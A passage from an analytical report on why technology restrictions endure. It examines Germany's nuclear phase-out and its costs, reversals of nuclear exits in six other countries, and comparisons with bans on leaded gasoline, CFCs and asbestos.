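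Early compensation did not guarantee that the exit would last. The 2002 quotas compensated the companies from the start, which may explain why they signed the agreement, but they welcomed an extension as soon as a friendly government offered one. The 2011 law has lasted longer, although it initially offered them no compensation.

The settlement ended the lawsuits before the most difficult years of the exit. By the time energy prices soared in 2022, the companies had accepted payment for their unused quotas, handed over the waste and planned the closures. They no longer had a court case that might have given them leverage. It is hard to say how much these things influenced them, because they were moving into other businesses anyway.

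### The winter of the gas crisis

In 2021, Germany got more than half of its imported natural gas from Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it cut deliveries, and gas and electricity prices rose sharply. Germany still had three reactors running, and by law they had to close at the end of the year.

Within the governing coalition, the Free Democrats wanted to keep the reactors open for longer, while the Greens wanted to close them nearly on time. In October Chancellor Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, settled the argument by letting all three run until April 15, 2023, using only the fuel they already had.

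Dimitrios Glynos and Hendrik Scharf, whose study TU Dresden (2024) summarizes, estimated that the short delay lowered German electricity prices by €9 per MWh. It also reduced generation from gas plants by 1.6 million MWh in Germany and 2.9 million MWh in Europe as a whole. Jarvis estimates that the earlier closures raised prices by an average of only €1.20 from 2011 to 2019, although they involved many more reactors. The value lost by closing reactors depends on what the substitutes cost at the time, and in 2022 they were extremely expensive.

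This was the most serious attempt to weaken the 2011 law. Demand for the reactors' electricity was very high and one governing party defended them, yet the shutdown deadline was extended by only three and a half months.

### What the exit cost

The best-known estimate comes from Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly power-plant data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each plant's output from demand, fuel prices, weather and other conditions. They ran the model with the closures and again as if the reactors had stayed open, and compared the results to see which plants had replaced the reactors. They then estimated what the replacement electricity cost to produce and how much harm its pollution did.

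They concluded that the exit cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly because more people died from air pollution. Jarvis's thesis contains a slightly earlier, more detailed version. In its main scenario, the closures removed about 56 million MWh of nuclear electricity a year. Coal plants generated about 24 million MWh more, and oil and gas plants about 8 million more. Germany also imported more electricity and exported less. The table shows the resulting costs.

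| Effect of the exit | Billions of euros a year |
|---|---:|
| Cost of producing and importing electricity | 1.19 |
| Deaths from air pollution | 1.82 |
| Other illness from air pollution | 0.13 |
| Reduced nuclear waste and accident risk | −0.17 |
| **Total** | **about 3.0** |

The second row represents about 700 deaths a year, valued at €2.56 million each. This value affects the total more than any other assumption. At €6.7 million per death, closer to what American regulators use, Jarvis puts the harm from air pollution at about €5.4 billion a year, which brings the total to more than €6 billion. Varying the assumptions about renewable energy and nuclear risk as well gives totals from €1.4 billion to €8.7 billion. Jarvis also used readings from air-quality monitors near power plants to estimate deaths, and got just under 400. He preferred the higher figure because it covers more pollutants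 and relies on better modeling of how they spread. The 2020 draft put the cost at $12 billion a year, a figure that still circulates even though the published study replaced it.

The accident risk would have to be very high to justify these costs. At €3 billion a year, the exit would cost €63 billion between 2011 and 2032, when Jarvis assumes the reactors would otherwise have closed. An accident like Fukushima might cost €640 billion, so the exit would break even if it prevented a 10 percent chance of one. Jarvis cites an estimate that the world has a 50 percent chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors, so if they were as safe as the average reactor, the chance of such an accident in Germany over those 21 years was about 1 percent or less. A government might still prefer a known cost to a small risk of catastrophe, but it would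 have to be extremely cautious to choose the exit for that reason alone.

Supporters of the exit object that it made room for renewable energy. The Heinrich Böll Foundation calls it a "godsend" and notes that renewables now cover well over half of Germany's electricity needs. But most of that growth might have happened anyway, because the government guaranteed wind and solar producers an above-market price whether or not the reactors closed. Jarvis assumed that the exit had added 30 million MWh of renewable electricity a year by 2020, and also tried zero and 60 million. With 60 million, wind and solar replaced most of the lost nuclear output by the end of the period, and pollution hardly rose. But the total cost barely changed, because building that many wind and solar plants was expensive too. Someone who thinks Germany had to build them anyway would not count that expense against the exit.

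The foundation's figure for waste is also inconclusive, because most of the waste already existed in 2011 and closing the reactors early avoided only what they would have produced later.

Pro-nuclear campaigners argue that the published estimate is too low. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) attributes 24,000 premature deaths and 950 million tons of carbon dioxide to the exit by March 2026. That averages 1,600 deaths and 63 million tons a year over 15 years, compared with Jarvis's 700 deaths and 23 million tons. The estimates differ partly because WePlanet includes the six reactors that closed after 2019. WePlanet probably also assumes that coal replaced more of the missing electricity.

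WePlanet values the carbon dioxide at €74 billion. Jarvis leaves it out of the total because the European Union caps emissions from power plants and large factories, so if German plants emit more, companies elsewhere in Europe have to emit less. Someone who doubts that the cap works this well would add a climate cost, which Jarvis puts at €1.1 billion a year, assuming €50 a ton.

These disagreements bear more on the size of the loss than on whether there was one. The exit cost Germany billions of euros a year unless it is responsible for much of the country's renewable energy or nuclear accidents are far more likely than estimated. It is therefore much better evidence than CFCs or leaded gasoline against Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil's narrower claim about technologies that nothing else can replace. The evidence is not decisive, because other power plants could provide the same electricity.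 The loss was also small relative to Germany's economy of more than €3 trillion.

### The campaign to restart the reactors

In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, called the exit "a serious strategic mistake" that had left the country short of generating capacity, according to Brussels Signal's *Germany's shut down of nuclear plants a 'huge mistake', says Merz* (2026). The head of the International Energy Agency has called it a "historic mistake". But in April a former German finance minister argued that the exit had not harmed the country, according to Brussels Signal's *Former German finance minister claims nuclear phase-out has not harmed the country* (2026).

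Merz governs with the Social Democrats, who helped write the first exit law, and his government has not repealed the ban. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), the largest opposition party, has introduced a motion in parliament to restart closed reactors. The Christian Democrats and the AfD together hold a majority of seats, but the Christian Democrats refuse to work with the AfD.

In June 2026 a group of former nuclear plant managers and other experts wrote to Merz asking for a restart. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) describes their demands, which include a halt to dismantling, a change in the law and incentives for investors. They relied on a report in which the consultancy Radiant Energy Group and the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia concluded that companies could restore up to 14 reactors and that the electricity would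 be cheap enough to attract investors without subsidies.

But the letter concedes that the companies that own the plants have "no interest" in restarting them under current rules. It says this is because the companies no longer run the electricity grid, so high grid costs fall on customers instead. It adds that only the law is keeping other investors away.

Investors also have reason to hesitate because restoring a reactor would take years, and a later government could close it again. The 2010 extension was supposed to average 12 years, but the government suspended it after about three months. Companies that had invested because of it waited a decade for compensation and recovered only part of their money. Even if the law changed, investors would probably want a state guarantee before taking that risk.

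The campaign continued through the fall. On November 25, Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026) reported that experts at the think tank R21 were calling for a larger role for nuclear power. In early December, Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) treated Germany's next step as the big open question, as several other European countries were returning to nuclear power.

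### Law, politics or demolition

Germany's last three reactors received their dismantling permits between April 2023 and September 2024, and dismantling was under way at all three by August 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung äußert sich zum Stand des AKW-Rückbaus* (2026). The Radiant report says that even heavily dismantled plants could run again and that the option will remain open for several years. But it assumes that dismantling stops in January 2027, and it acknowledges that every delay adds to the damage. Its authors favor a restart, so these judgments are probably optimistic.

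The legal ban is the easiest of the three obstacles to remove. Since 2002, parliament has changed the permitted lifetimes of reactors four times, twice to extend them and twice to shorten them, and an ordinary majority could do so again. Germany lacks a governing coalition that wants to and an owner willing to run the plants. Politics is therefore the main reason the exit remains in place in December 2026, and the owners' lack of interest makes it easier for politicians to leave the law alone.

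Each year, as crews remove more equipment, the cost of restoring a reactor moves closer to the cost of building a new one, and Germany loses the cheap electricity that made the old plants worth keeping. If a future government then repealed the ban, few companies might want to build.

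## Nuclear exits that were reversed

Sweden, Belgium, Italy, Switzerland, Spain and Taiwan also decided to give up nuclear power, and by December 2026 all six had reversed the decision or were trying to. These cases help test whether Germany's exit has lasted because its reactors are closed and being dismantled.

Repealing a ban on new reactors has less immediate effect than letting a working reactor run longer. The working reactor keeps supplying electricity, but the repeal adds no electricity until a company spends several years and billions of euros building a new reactor.

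### Sweden

In March 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Swedes voted in an advisory referendum on nuclear power. All three options would eventually end its use, and parliament then set a deadline of 2010. But the most popular option also let companies finish the reactors they were building. Sweden had six reactors in operation at the time of the vote and twelve by 1985.

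Sweden forced only two of its reactors to close, in 1999 and 2005. Both were at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, and Danish politicians had long wanted them closed. Parliament had dropped the 2010 deadline for the phase-out in 1997. In June 2010 a center-right government, citing climate change and energy security, won a parliamentary vote, 174 to 172, to let companies replace old reactors at existing sites.

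Nobody built a replacement. Between 2015 and 2020, the owners closed four more Swedish reactors, twice as many as the phase-out had. The reactors made too little money because electricity was cheap, the state taxed nuclear capacity, and regulators required expensive new safety equipment.

Ulf Kristersson's government, which took office in October 2022, tried harder to get new reactors built. It replaced a target of 100 percent renewable electricity with one of 100 percent fossil-free electricity and planned 5,000 megawatts of new nuclear capacity, according to the Chinese state news agency report *瑞典时隔40多年再建反应堆 北欧核电迎复苏潮* (新华网, 2026). Since 2024 Swedish law has not limited the number of reactors or confined them to existing sites. Parliament opened more of the coast to reactors in June 2026, according to the government press release *Fler möjliga platser för ny kärnkraft vid Sveriges kust*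 (Regeringskansliet, 2026).

That month the government also decided to take a 60 percent stake in Videberg Kraft, as World Nuclear News' *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft* (2026) reports. The company plans to build three small modular reactors near the Ringhals plant. These are smaller than ordinary reactors, and factories can make more of their parts in advance. The project is Sweden's most advanced sixteen years after the country lifted its ban, and it depends on the state as majority owner. The first reactor might be ready around 2035. The European Commission must still approve the state's support. The government expects approval in late 2027, and Demokraatti's *Ruotsi päätti tukea uutta ydinenergiahanketta* (2026) says that full construction will start only after that.

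### Belgium

Belgium's 2003 law, passed while the Greens were in government, banned new reactors and required each of the seven existing ones to close after 40 years. The first closures were due in 2015, but parliament gave the three oldest reactors another ten years. As a result, all seven were still running when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and they supplied about half of the country's electricity.

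Three weeks after the invasion, the government decided to keep the two newest reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, open until 2035. The Greens were again in the coalition and held the energy ministry, but they accepted the extension. The other five reactors closed between September 2022 and November 2025.

In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed the 2003 nuclear phase-out law by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. Bart De Wever's new government wanted nuclear power to have a long-term future in the country. Two more reactors still closed later that year because their owner, the French company Engie, had prepared for closure and did not want to keep running them.

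Engie had also been reluctant to extend Doel 4 and Tihange 3. To persuade it, the previous government agreed to co-own them and to take responsibility for the company's nuclear waste in return for €15 billion. De Wever now wants the state to buy all seven reactors, including the closed ones. The Brussels Times' *Belgian government and Engie miss second deadline for nuclear reactor takeover deal* (2026) reports that the talks produced no agreement by the end of September or by November 4. The new target is December 12, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026). In case the talks fail, De Wever has prepared draft laws to force a sale, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026).

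The owners of Germany's closed reactors are not interested in running them either. The Belgian case suggests that a determined government can overcome an owner's reluctance if it is willing to pay and the plants still work.

### Italy

Italy built four nuclear reactors, one of which had closed permanently before the Chernobyl disaster. In November 1987, a year and a half after the disaster, Italians voted on three narrow questions, such as whether the state could choose a site for a plant when local authorities failed to agree on one. About 80 percent of the valid votes on that question were against letting the state keep this power. The government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and by 1990 it had permanently closed the other three reactors.

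In 2009 Silvio Berlusconi's government passed a law to bring nuclear power back to Italy. Opponents forced a referendum, which took place in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident. About 94 percent voted to cancel the plan, and turnout was high enough to make the result binding. Italy's exit therefore still held more than twenty years after its last reactor closed.

Italy's second attempt to return to nuclear energy has gone further than its first. On September 23, 2026, the Senate gave final approval to a bill from Giorgia Meloni's government by 81 votes to 51. *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (Zampano, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists climate targets, insecure energy supplies since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and rising electricity demand, partly from data centers, among the government's reasons.

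The bill gives the government 12 months from the day it takes effect to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and site selection. It doesn't authorize any reactor or choose any site. The energy minister thinks the first plants could open in 2033 or 2034, but Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) points out that this is a forecast, not a legal deadline. Italy has not built a national store for its existing waste because none of the places that experts judged suitable agreed to host it. Greenpeace Italy and three other environmental groups dismissed the bill as an empty box.

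### Switzerland

In 2017 Swiss voters approved an energy law that banned new reactors but let the existing five run for as long as they were safe. One has closed since, in 2019, because its owner did not think it was worth upgrading. The ban therefore affected only new reactors, which few companies wanted to build at the prices of the time.

Parliament voted to lift the ban in 2026, mainly with support from right and center-right parties. The lower house passed the change on June 18 by 108 votes to 57, according to TicinoNews' *Cade il divieto di costruire nuove centrali nucleari* (2026). Supporters cited growing electricity demand and the need to use less fossil fuel, according to Federalna's *Švicarski parlament podržao ukidanje zabrane izgradnje novih nuklearnih elektrana* (2026).

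Opponents then collected more than 131,800 signatures to defend the ban, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). This exceeds the 50,000 needed to force a popular vote, so the ban stays in force until the public decides.

### Spain

In 2019 the owners of Spain's seven reactors and the state waste company agreed, without an act of parliament, to close the reactors between 2027 and 2035. The two at Almaraz were to close first, in 2027 and 2028.

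The government that had made the agreement began to retreat from it before any of the seven had closed. In August 2026, Pedro Sánchez's Socialist-led government extended Almaraz's license to June 2030 after the nuclear regulator gave conditional approval, according to Economía Digital's *El Gobierno renueva la autorización de Almaraz y prolonga su vida* (2026). The decision came amid worries about energy prices and supply security. El Plural's *Almaraz reabre la batalla nuclear* (2026) reports that Sánchez's allies on the left opposed the extension, while the conservative People's Party and the far-right Vox supported it.

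Conservative parties won the general election on November 29. Heatmap News notes that energy was not the deciding issue. But the People's Party and Vox had both promised to cancel the closures, according to Europa Press' *La derogación del cierre nuclear, promesa y reto* (2026), so the remaining closure dates may soon be scrapped.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) has opposed nuclear power since its founding in 1986. After it returned to government in 2016, it passed a law setting a goal of closing all six reactors by 2025, when the last of their 40-year licenses would expire. In November 2018, while all six still had licenses, voters abolished that law in a referendum. The referendum did not change the limit on how long a reactor could run, however, and the government said it would not extend any of the licenses. The reactors closed one by one as planned.

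In May 2025 the opposition parties, which control the legislature, raised that limit to 60 years. The last running reactor, at the Maanshan plant, closed a few days later. A referendum that August on restarting the plant failed because too few people voted.

Since then the government has also changed course. Taipower, the state electricity company, applied in March 2026 to restart Maanshan. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026) reports that the regulator has finished reviewing the plan but Taipower must still carry out safety inspections and earthquake assessments. The economy minister has said the plant could reopen as soon as 2028.

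Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so expensive gas strengthened the case for a nuclear restart. *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (Liu, 2026) reports that high world prices had added more than NT$70 billion ($2.15 billion) to Taipower's gas costs by the end of August 2026, and that business groups were urging the government to move faster. The opposition also argued that Taiwan's chip and AI industries need the power.

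On November 28, 2026, about 62 percent of voters in Taiwan backed using nuclear power and ending the phase-out policy. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) notes that the result does not repeal the remaining phase-out provisions or authorize a restart.

### Does the state of the plants explain the outcome?

For each attempt at reversal, the table gives the year of the main vote or government decision, the number of reactors that had closed by then, and the outcome. Italy and Taiwan appear twice because each had two attempts.

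| Country | Year of vote or decision | Closed by then | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Sweden | 2010 | 2 of 12 | New reactors legal, none under construction; 6 old ones left |
| Belgium | 2022 | 0 of 7 | Exit law repealed; 2 reactors extended to 2035, 5 closed |
| Italy | 2009 | 4 of 4 | Voters canceled the plan in 2011 |
| Italy | 2026 | 4 of 4 | Bill passed; no detailed rules or sites yet |
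| Switzerland | 2026 | 1 of 5 | Ban in force until a popular vote |
| Spain | 2026 | 0 of 7 | 2 reactors extended to 2030 |
| Taiwan | 2018 | 0 of 6 | Law abolished, but all 6 reactors closed |
| Taiwan | 2025 | 5 of 6 | Restart of one plant possible from 2028 |

Reversals have led to more nuclear electricity only where reactors were still operating. Belgium and Spain each extended the lives of two reactors. No reactor that closed under any of these exits has restarted.

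Taiwan may soon become an exception by restarting a closed plant, Maanshan, but its last reactor had been closed for less than a year when Taipower applied to restart the plant, and nobody had dismantled it. The economy ministry also thinks it could restart the Kuosheng plant, which closed between 2021 and 2023, but not Chinshan, the oldest plant and the first to close. A reactor can apparently still be worth restarting a few years after it closes.

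However, countries with working reactors do not always reverse an exit. Taiwan let six licensed reactors close after its 2018 vote, and Germany extended its last three reactors by only three and a half months in the winter of the 2022 gas crisis. Belgium, which faced the same crisis and also had Greens in its government, extended two reactors by ten years.

One reason for the difference is that Belgium depended more on nuclear power. Its reactors supplied about half of its electricity, compared with about 6 percent for Germany's last three. Belgium also made its decision more than three years before the two reactors were due to close, which left time to negotiate with Engie, order fuel and plan repairs. Germany settled the question about ten weeks before its deadline.

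Italy is the strongest counterexample to the idea that dismantling reactors makes a nuclear exit last. Closing its old plants left it with no usable reactors, but later governments still wanted new ones, and parliament voted twice to bring nuclear power back. The closures may even have made the 2026 bill easier to pass, since the bill does not commit any company to spend money or any town to accept a reactor. The government can also argue that small modular reactors are not the technology voters rejected.

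Dismantling reactors makes it harder to resume nuclear power, but does less to keep the ban in law. If Germany repealed its ban after dismantling its reactors, it would be in much the same position as Italy. Sweden's experience after 2010 suggests that allowing new reactors can have very little effect when electricity is cheap and the state does not share construction costs.

The reversals also give some support to the weak form of the claim that demand defeats restrictions. Belgium, Spain and Taiwan reversed their exits when energy was expensive or supplies looked insecure, which made the electricity they were giving up more valuable. But the same pressure in 2022 did not stop Germany from closing its reactors, and in Sweden plants closed because demand was weak, even though the law allowed them to keep running.

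## What the lasting restrictions have in common

The first five restrictions in the table held through a serious attempt to end or weaken them. Italy's nuclear exit held against one attempt but is losing to another. The next eight fell or, in Brazil's case, did not stop the mining for long. Leaded aviation fuel, which the United States has not banned, is included for comparison. A dash means there is no reliable answer.

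| Case | Forgone value | Evidence of harm | Phasing | Compensation | Substitute | Industry split | Hard to undo | Attempt and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US leaded gasoline, 1973 | Under 2¢ a gallon | Thin at first, strong by 1982 | 23 years | Extra time; trading from 1982 | Cheap | Yes | Cars that need unleaded | Lawsuits, 1981–82 review: held |
| CFCs, 1987 | Small | Disputed, then strong from 1988 | 9 years; 23 in poorer countries | Fund for poorer countries | Cheap for users | Yes | Investment in substitutes | 1995 bills in Congress: held |
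| French asbestos, 1997 | — | Strong | Almost none | Temporary exceptions | For most uses | — | — | WTO case: held |
| US asbestos, 2024 | Up to $43m a year | Strong | Up to 13 years | Extra time | Yes | Slight | Little so far | 2025 review, 2026 ruling: held so far |
| German nuclear, 2011 | €3–8bn a year | Accident abroad | 12 years | €2.4bn, in 2021 | Costlier electricity | No | Closed reactors | Lawsuits, 2022 gas crisis: held |
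| Italian nuclear, 1987 | — | Accident abroad | 3 years | — | Other power plants | — | All reactors closed | Held in 2011; return approved in 2026 |
| US leaded gasoline, 1925 | Disputed | Worker deaths; public harm unproven | None | None | Disputed | No | Nothing | Seller resumed within about a year |
| US asbestos, 1989 | $450–800m in total | Strong | 7 years | None | For some products | — | Little | Court struck down most of it, 1991 |
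| German nuclear, 2002 | Large | Accident abroad | About 20 years | Output quotas | Costlier electricity | No | Little | Extended in 2010 |
| Belgian nuclear, 2003 | Large | — | 12–22 years | — | Costlier electricity | — | Nothing by 2022 | Extended in 2022, repealed in 2025 |
| Swedish nuclear, 1980 | Small when power was cheap | Accident abroad | 30 years | — | Other power plants | — | 2 of 12 reactors closed | Lifted in 2010 |
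| Spanish nuclear, 2019 | — | — | 8–16 years | — | Other power plants | — | Nothing | First closures postponed in 2026 |
| Taiwanese nuclear, after 2016 | — | — | Until 2025 | — | Imported fuel | — | Nothing by 2018 | Law abolished in 2018; restart planned |
| Brazilian asbestos, 2017 | — | Strong | None | None | Yes, at home | — | Nothing | Exports resumed; banned again in 2026 |
| US aviation fuel | Unknown | Strong | Target of 2030 | None from Washington | Partial | — | Nothing | No ban yet |

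None of the conditions separates the restrictions that held from the ones that fell. Some kind of substitute was available for all five that held, but also for at least six of the eight that fell. Governments spread four of the five that held, and six of the eight that fell, over several years. A condition that is about as common among failures as among successes may still be necessary, but it cannot explain why some restrictions held and others fell.

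Four of the five lasting restrictions had strong evidence of harm behind them by the time of their hardest test, compared with two of the eight that failed. This gap mostly reflects the difference between chemicals and reactors, because five of the eight failures are nuclear exits, where the case for closure rested more on fear of an accident than on measured illness. Among the chemicals, strong evidence was not enough to save the 1989 asbestos rule or close Brazil's mine.

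### What the pairs rule out

Congress banned lead from road gasoline but not from aviation gasoline. Both contained the same lead, so evidence of harm cannot explain the difference. It also explains little about the two restrictions on leaded gasoline for cars. The 1925 suspension followed several well-publicized deaths, while EPA proposed its first health-based limits in 1972 with few published studies to support them. By then a federal agency could act before harm was fully proven, and carmakers were about to need unleaded fuel.

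The strongest evidence arrived in 1982, during the White House review of the limits. Small refineries were also closing around that time, for reasons unrelated to lead. Federal controls on oil prices and supplies had favored them in the 1970s. Newell and Rogers note that the number of refineries rose from 268 in 1973 to 324 in 1981, and that most were small. The government removed the last controls in 1981, and within two years the number had fallen back to its 1973 level. Many of the limits' opponents were therefore going out of business while EPA was making its decision, which makes it harder to say how much the new evidence or the split among refiners contributed.

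The two American asbestos rules rested on similar evidence. Between 1989 and 2024, Congress rewrote the law and companies replaced nearly all asbestos products, so comparing these two rules alone cannot show which change mattered more. EPA's 2024 rule on the solvent methylene chloride is a useful third case because it relied on the same rewritten law. It prohibited 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and put strict controls on the other 13 (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The Fifth Circuit vacated it two months before dismissing the challenges to the 2024 asbestos rule, so the new law was not enough to protect a rule that affected many users. The trade associations challenging the asbestos rule did not name any member it would harm, although that may have been due as much to careless lawyering as to a lack of members facing harm.

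Germany and Belgium both had Greens in government during the gas crisis of 2022, but only Belgium abandoned its nuclear phase-out. The two countries differed much more in how heavily they still depended on their reactors than in how they compensated the companies. Compensation does not explain the different outcomes, because both governments took over responsibility for nuclear waste, Germany's as the companies left the business and Belgium's to persuade Engie to stay. Relieving a company of a liability apparently helps a government whether it wants to close a reactor or keep it open.

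Germany's two nuclear exits are a closer comparison because they involved the same companies and mostly the same reactors. The exit that compensated the companies in advance was the one that did not last.

### Conditions that came too late

A condition can help a restriction survive a challenge only if it exists before the challenge is over. Germany's settlement with its power companies came too late to explain how the nuclear exit survived their main lawsuit, and the dismantling of the last three reactors came too late to explain how it survived the gas crisis. The closure of eight reactors in 2011 might help explain both, since it happened before either challenge was over.

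EPA introduced trading in lead rights in the same 1982 rules that ended the White House review. Loeb argues that the savings from trading helped create a consensus for those rules, but trading cannot explain why the limits had survived in court six years earlier. The Multilateral Fund was created three years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, so it cannot explain why they signed, though it could still have influenced whether poorer countries joined the treaty and obeyed it.

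DuPont changed sides a year before the Montreal Protocol, and large refiners did so before EPA tightened the lead limits. But in both cases, regulation or the threat of it came before the split in industry.

Slow phasing also lets opponents ask for less than repeal. When the chlorine producer Olin left the asbestos lawsuit in May 2026, it said this would let it concentrate on its request to EPA for a two-year extension, according to Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA's Chrysotile Asbestos Rule*. An extension would leave the ban in place. But a long schedule also gives opponents more elections to win and more crises to use. Belgium's 2003 law let the newest reactors run until 2025, so they were still operating when gas became scarce.

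### Was demand ever strong?

A believer in demand pull can reply that these restrictions held because people never badly wanted the technologies. They wanted octane, cold refrigerators and electricity, and switched once they could get them another way. The reply is correct about leaded gasoline. By EPA's estimates, the 1986 limit saved drivers more on maintenance and fuel than it cost refiners, so it produced a net gain. Newell and Rogers add that the projected cost fell from $608 million in 1986 to $441 million in 1992, because drivers were going to buy less leaded gasoline anyway.

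Officials had to act when the loss looked larger, or at least less certain, than it turned out to be. During the oil shortages of the 1970s, oil companies told EPA that removing lead would make gasoline unaffordable and leave them without money for exploration, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2011), which campaigned for the limits. DuPont's substitutes for CFCs were not yet on sale when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. So the reply weakens these cases as evidence that a restriction can survive a large loss, but not as evidence that governments will risk one.

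Germany's nuclear exit withstands the objection best. Germany gave up working plants that produced electricity much more cheaply than most of what replaced them, and it went ahead just after a winter when electricity was extremely expensive.

Even so, the €3 billion to €8 billion a year that Jarvis and colleagues estimated is only about 0.1 to 0.3 percent of Germany's economy. By their figures, the closures raised wholesale prices by about 3 percent from 2011 to 2019. Germany shows that a rich country will accept a loss of billions of euros a year for more than a decade. None of the cases shows what would happen if a restriction cost several percent of national income, or if the restricted technology had no substitute.

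### Who loses, and who can organize

The economist Mancur Olson argued that a few people who each have a lot at stake organize more easily than many people who each have a little. Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, apply this to environmental rules. In situations they call Olsonian, a rule's costs fall on a few firms and its benefits are spread across the public. They expect such a rule to be unstable because the firms will fight harder than the public. In Stiglerian situations, named after the economist George Stigler, the regulated firms benefit and the costs are widely spread, so the firms lobby to keep the rule and it tends to last. Oye and Maxwell conclude that compensation can give firms in Olsonian situations similar reasons to support a rule.

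The limits on CFCs and lead fit this well once DuPont and the large refiners expected to gain from them. Germany's 2002 nuclear exit does not, because the companies received compensation and still welcomed the extension eight years later. The likely reason is that compensation protects a restriction better when it would lose its value if the restriction ended. A refiner's spare lead rights were worth money only while the limits lasted, and DuPont could sell its expensive substitutes only if customers could not buy CFCs. The German quotas only let the companies do some of what they could have done without the law, so repeal would have given them more electricity to sell.

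Olson's argument also helps explain why Germany's second exit lasted despite its cost. A loss of €3 billion a year, spread over about 83 million people, is €36 each. The power companies had more at stake and did organize, but their coal and gas plants gained from the closures. A restriction can apparently last despite a large loss if the people who bear it are numerous and hard to identify. This qualifies Becker's model, in which larger losses provoke more opposition.

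### Why some reforms last

*Reforms at Risk*, by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, examines what happened to six major American reforms after they passed, including those of taxes, farm subsidies and airlines. Kamarck's *Reinventing Reform* reviews the outcomes. Congress removed many tax breaks in 1986, but by 2005 it had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which undid parts of the reform. It cut farm subsidies in 1996 and had restored much of the money by 2002. It almost immediately repealed a 1988 expansion of Medicare, the health program for older Americans, after wealthier retirees objected to paying for coverage they already had.

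Airline deregulation and the trading system for the pollution that causes acid rain both lasted. Patashnik argues that reforms last when they destroy the arrangements that kept the old policy in place. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes how deregulation abolished the agency that had defended the old rules and bankrupted the airlines that had gained most from them. New airlines appeared and invested in routes that made sense only under the new system.

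Something similar happened with lead, because carmakers, drivers and large refiners all came to own equipment that was worth owning only if gasoline was unleaded. The 2002 German law changed much less, since the same companies kept running most of the same reactors, and the parties that disliked the law undid it when they won an election. The 2011 law was harder to undo because the Christian Democrats had written it.

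That last point may apply more widely. In several cases, the politicians most likely to end a restriction became responsible for it. The Reagan administration tightened the lead limits, and the Trump administration defended the Biden-era asbestos ban in court. According to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), one of the challengers, an administration lawyer told the judges that if EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear what chemical it could ever ban. To some extent this only restates the outcome, since a restriction survives when the people who could end it decide not to. In Germany it does explain the outcome, because the Christian Democrats changed sides years before the court ruling and the gas crisis.

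Patashnik and Zelizer warn in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that policies do not automatically create their own support. Whether a policy does depends on its design, its opponents and later elections, and they doubt that a single factor can explain which policies last. The comparisons here support that view. Brazil's ruling, for example, produced no new industry with an interest in keeping the mine closed, and the mine's owner found a state government willing to help it export.

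### When an industry splits

Drahos (2025), in *Breaking ranks*, followed the oil and gas industry through three American presidencies. In 2016, under Barack Obama, EPA limited leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, from new oil and gas facilities. EPA rescinded the limits under Donald Trump, and Congress restored them under Joe Biden in 2021. The rule stayed much the same while the companies' positions changed, which makes the reasons for those changes easier to identify. Drahos interviewed 71 people, including company executives, lobbyists, investors and campaigners, and read internal company documents released by a congressional inquiry.

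Under Obama, the industry opposed the rule, and more than 30 companies and their trade associations publicly objected to it or asked for weaker limits. A few companies privately wanted federal regulation but kept quiet because they feared losing influence with other companies. Some executives also worried that if the industry accepted a little regulation, much more would follow.

Under Trump, 12 companies publicly supported federal regulation, beginning with ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and Equinor. Finding and fixing leaks had become cheaper, and some large companies were already doing it. Investors were also pressing them. By August 2019, 140 investors with more than $5.5 trillion in assets had called for continued federal rules. Executives believed that leaks anywhere in the industry damaged natural gas's reputation, and that voluntary action by a few companies would not repair it.

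The split did not save the rule, because the administration and most of the industry still wanted it gone. In 2021, when restoring it looked inevitable, the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's largest trade association, endorsed federal regulation, partly to gain influence over the details.

The methane case is therefore a reason for caution about giving the split among companies much of the credit in the lead and CFC cases. Companies have good reason to support a rule they expect to last, so a secure restriction may cause a split as well as result from one. DuPont, for example, already expected regulation when it changed its position in 1986. The large refiners are better evidence that a split can protect a rule, because they defended the lead limits when the White House seemed likely to relax them.

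Drahos's evidence has limits. Some rivals alleged that the executives wanted to burden smaller competitors, and executives may not admit to such a motive. The companies also supported some form of regulation without saying how strict it should be.

### Surveys of technological restraint

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which actors could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of harm to others. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, also from AI Impacts, Rick Korzekwa draws lessons from three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger.

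| Technology | Value at stake | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year, for $1–10 billion a year | Opposition from climate scientists and activists |
| Nuclear power | Tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries, and thousands of lives | Bans and costly safety rules |
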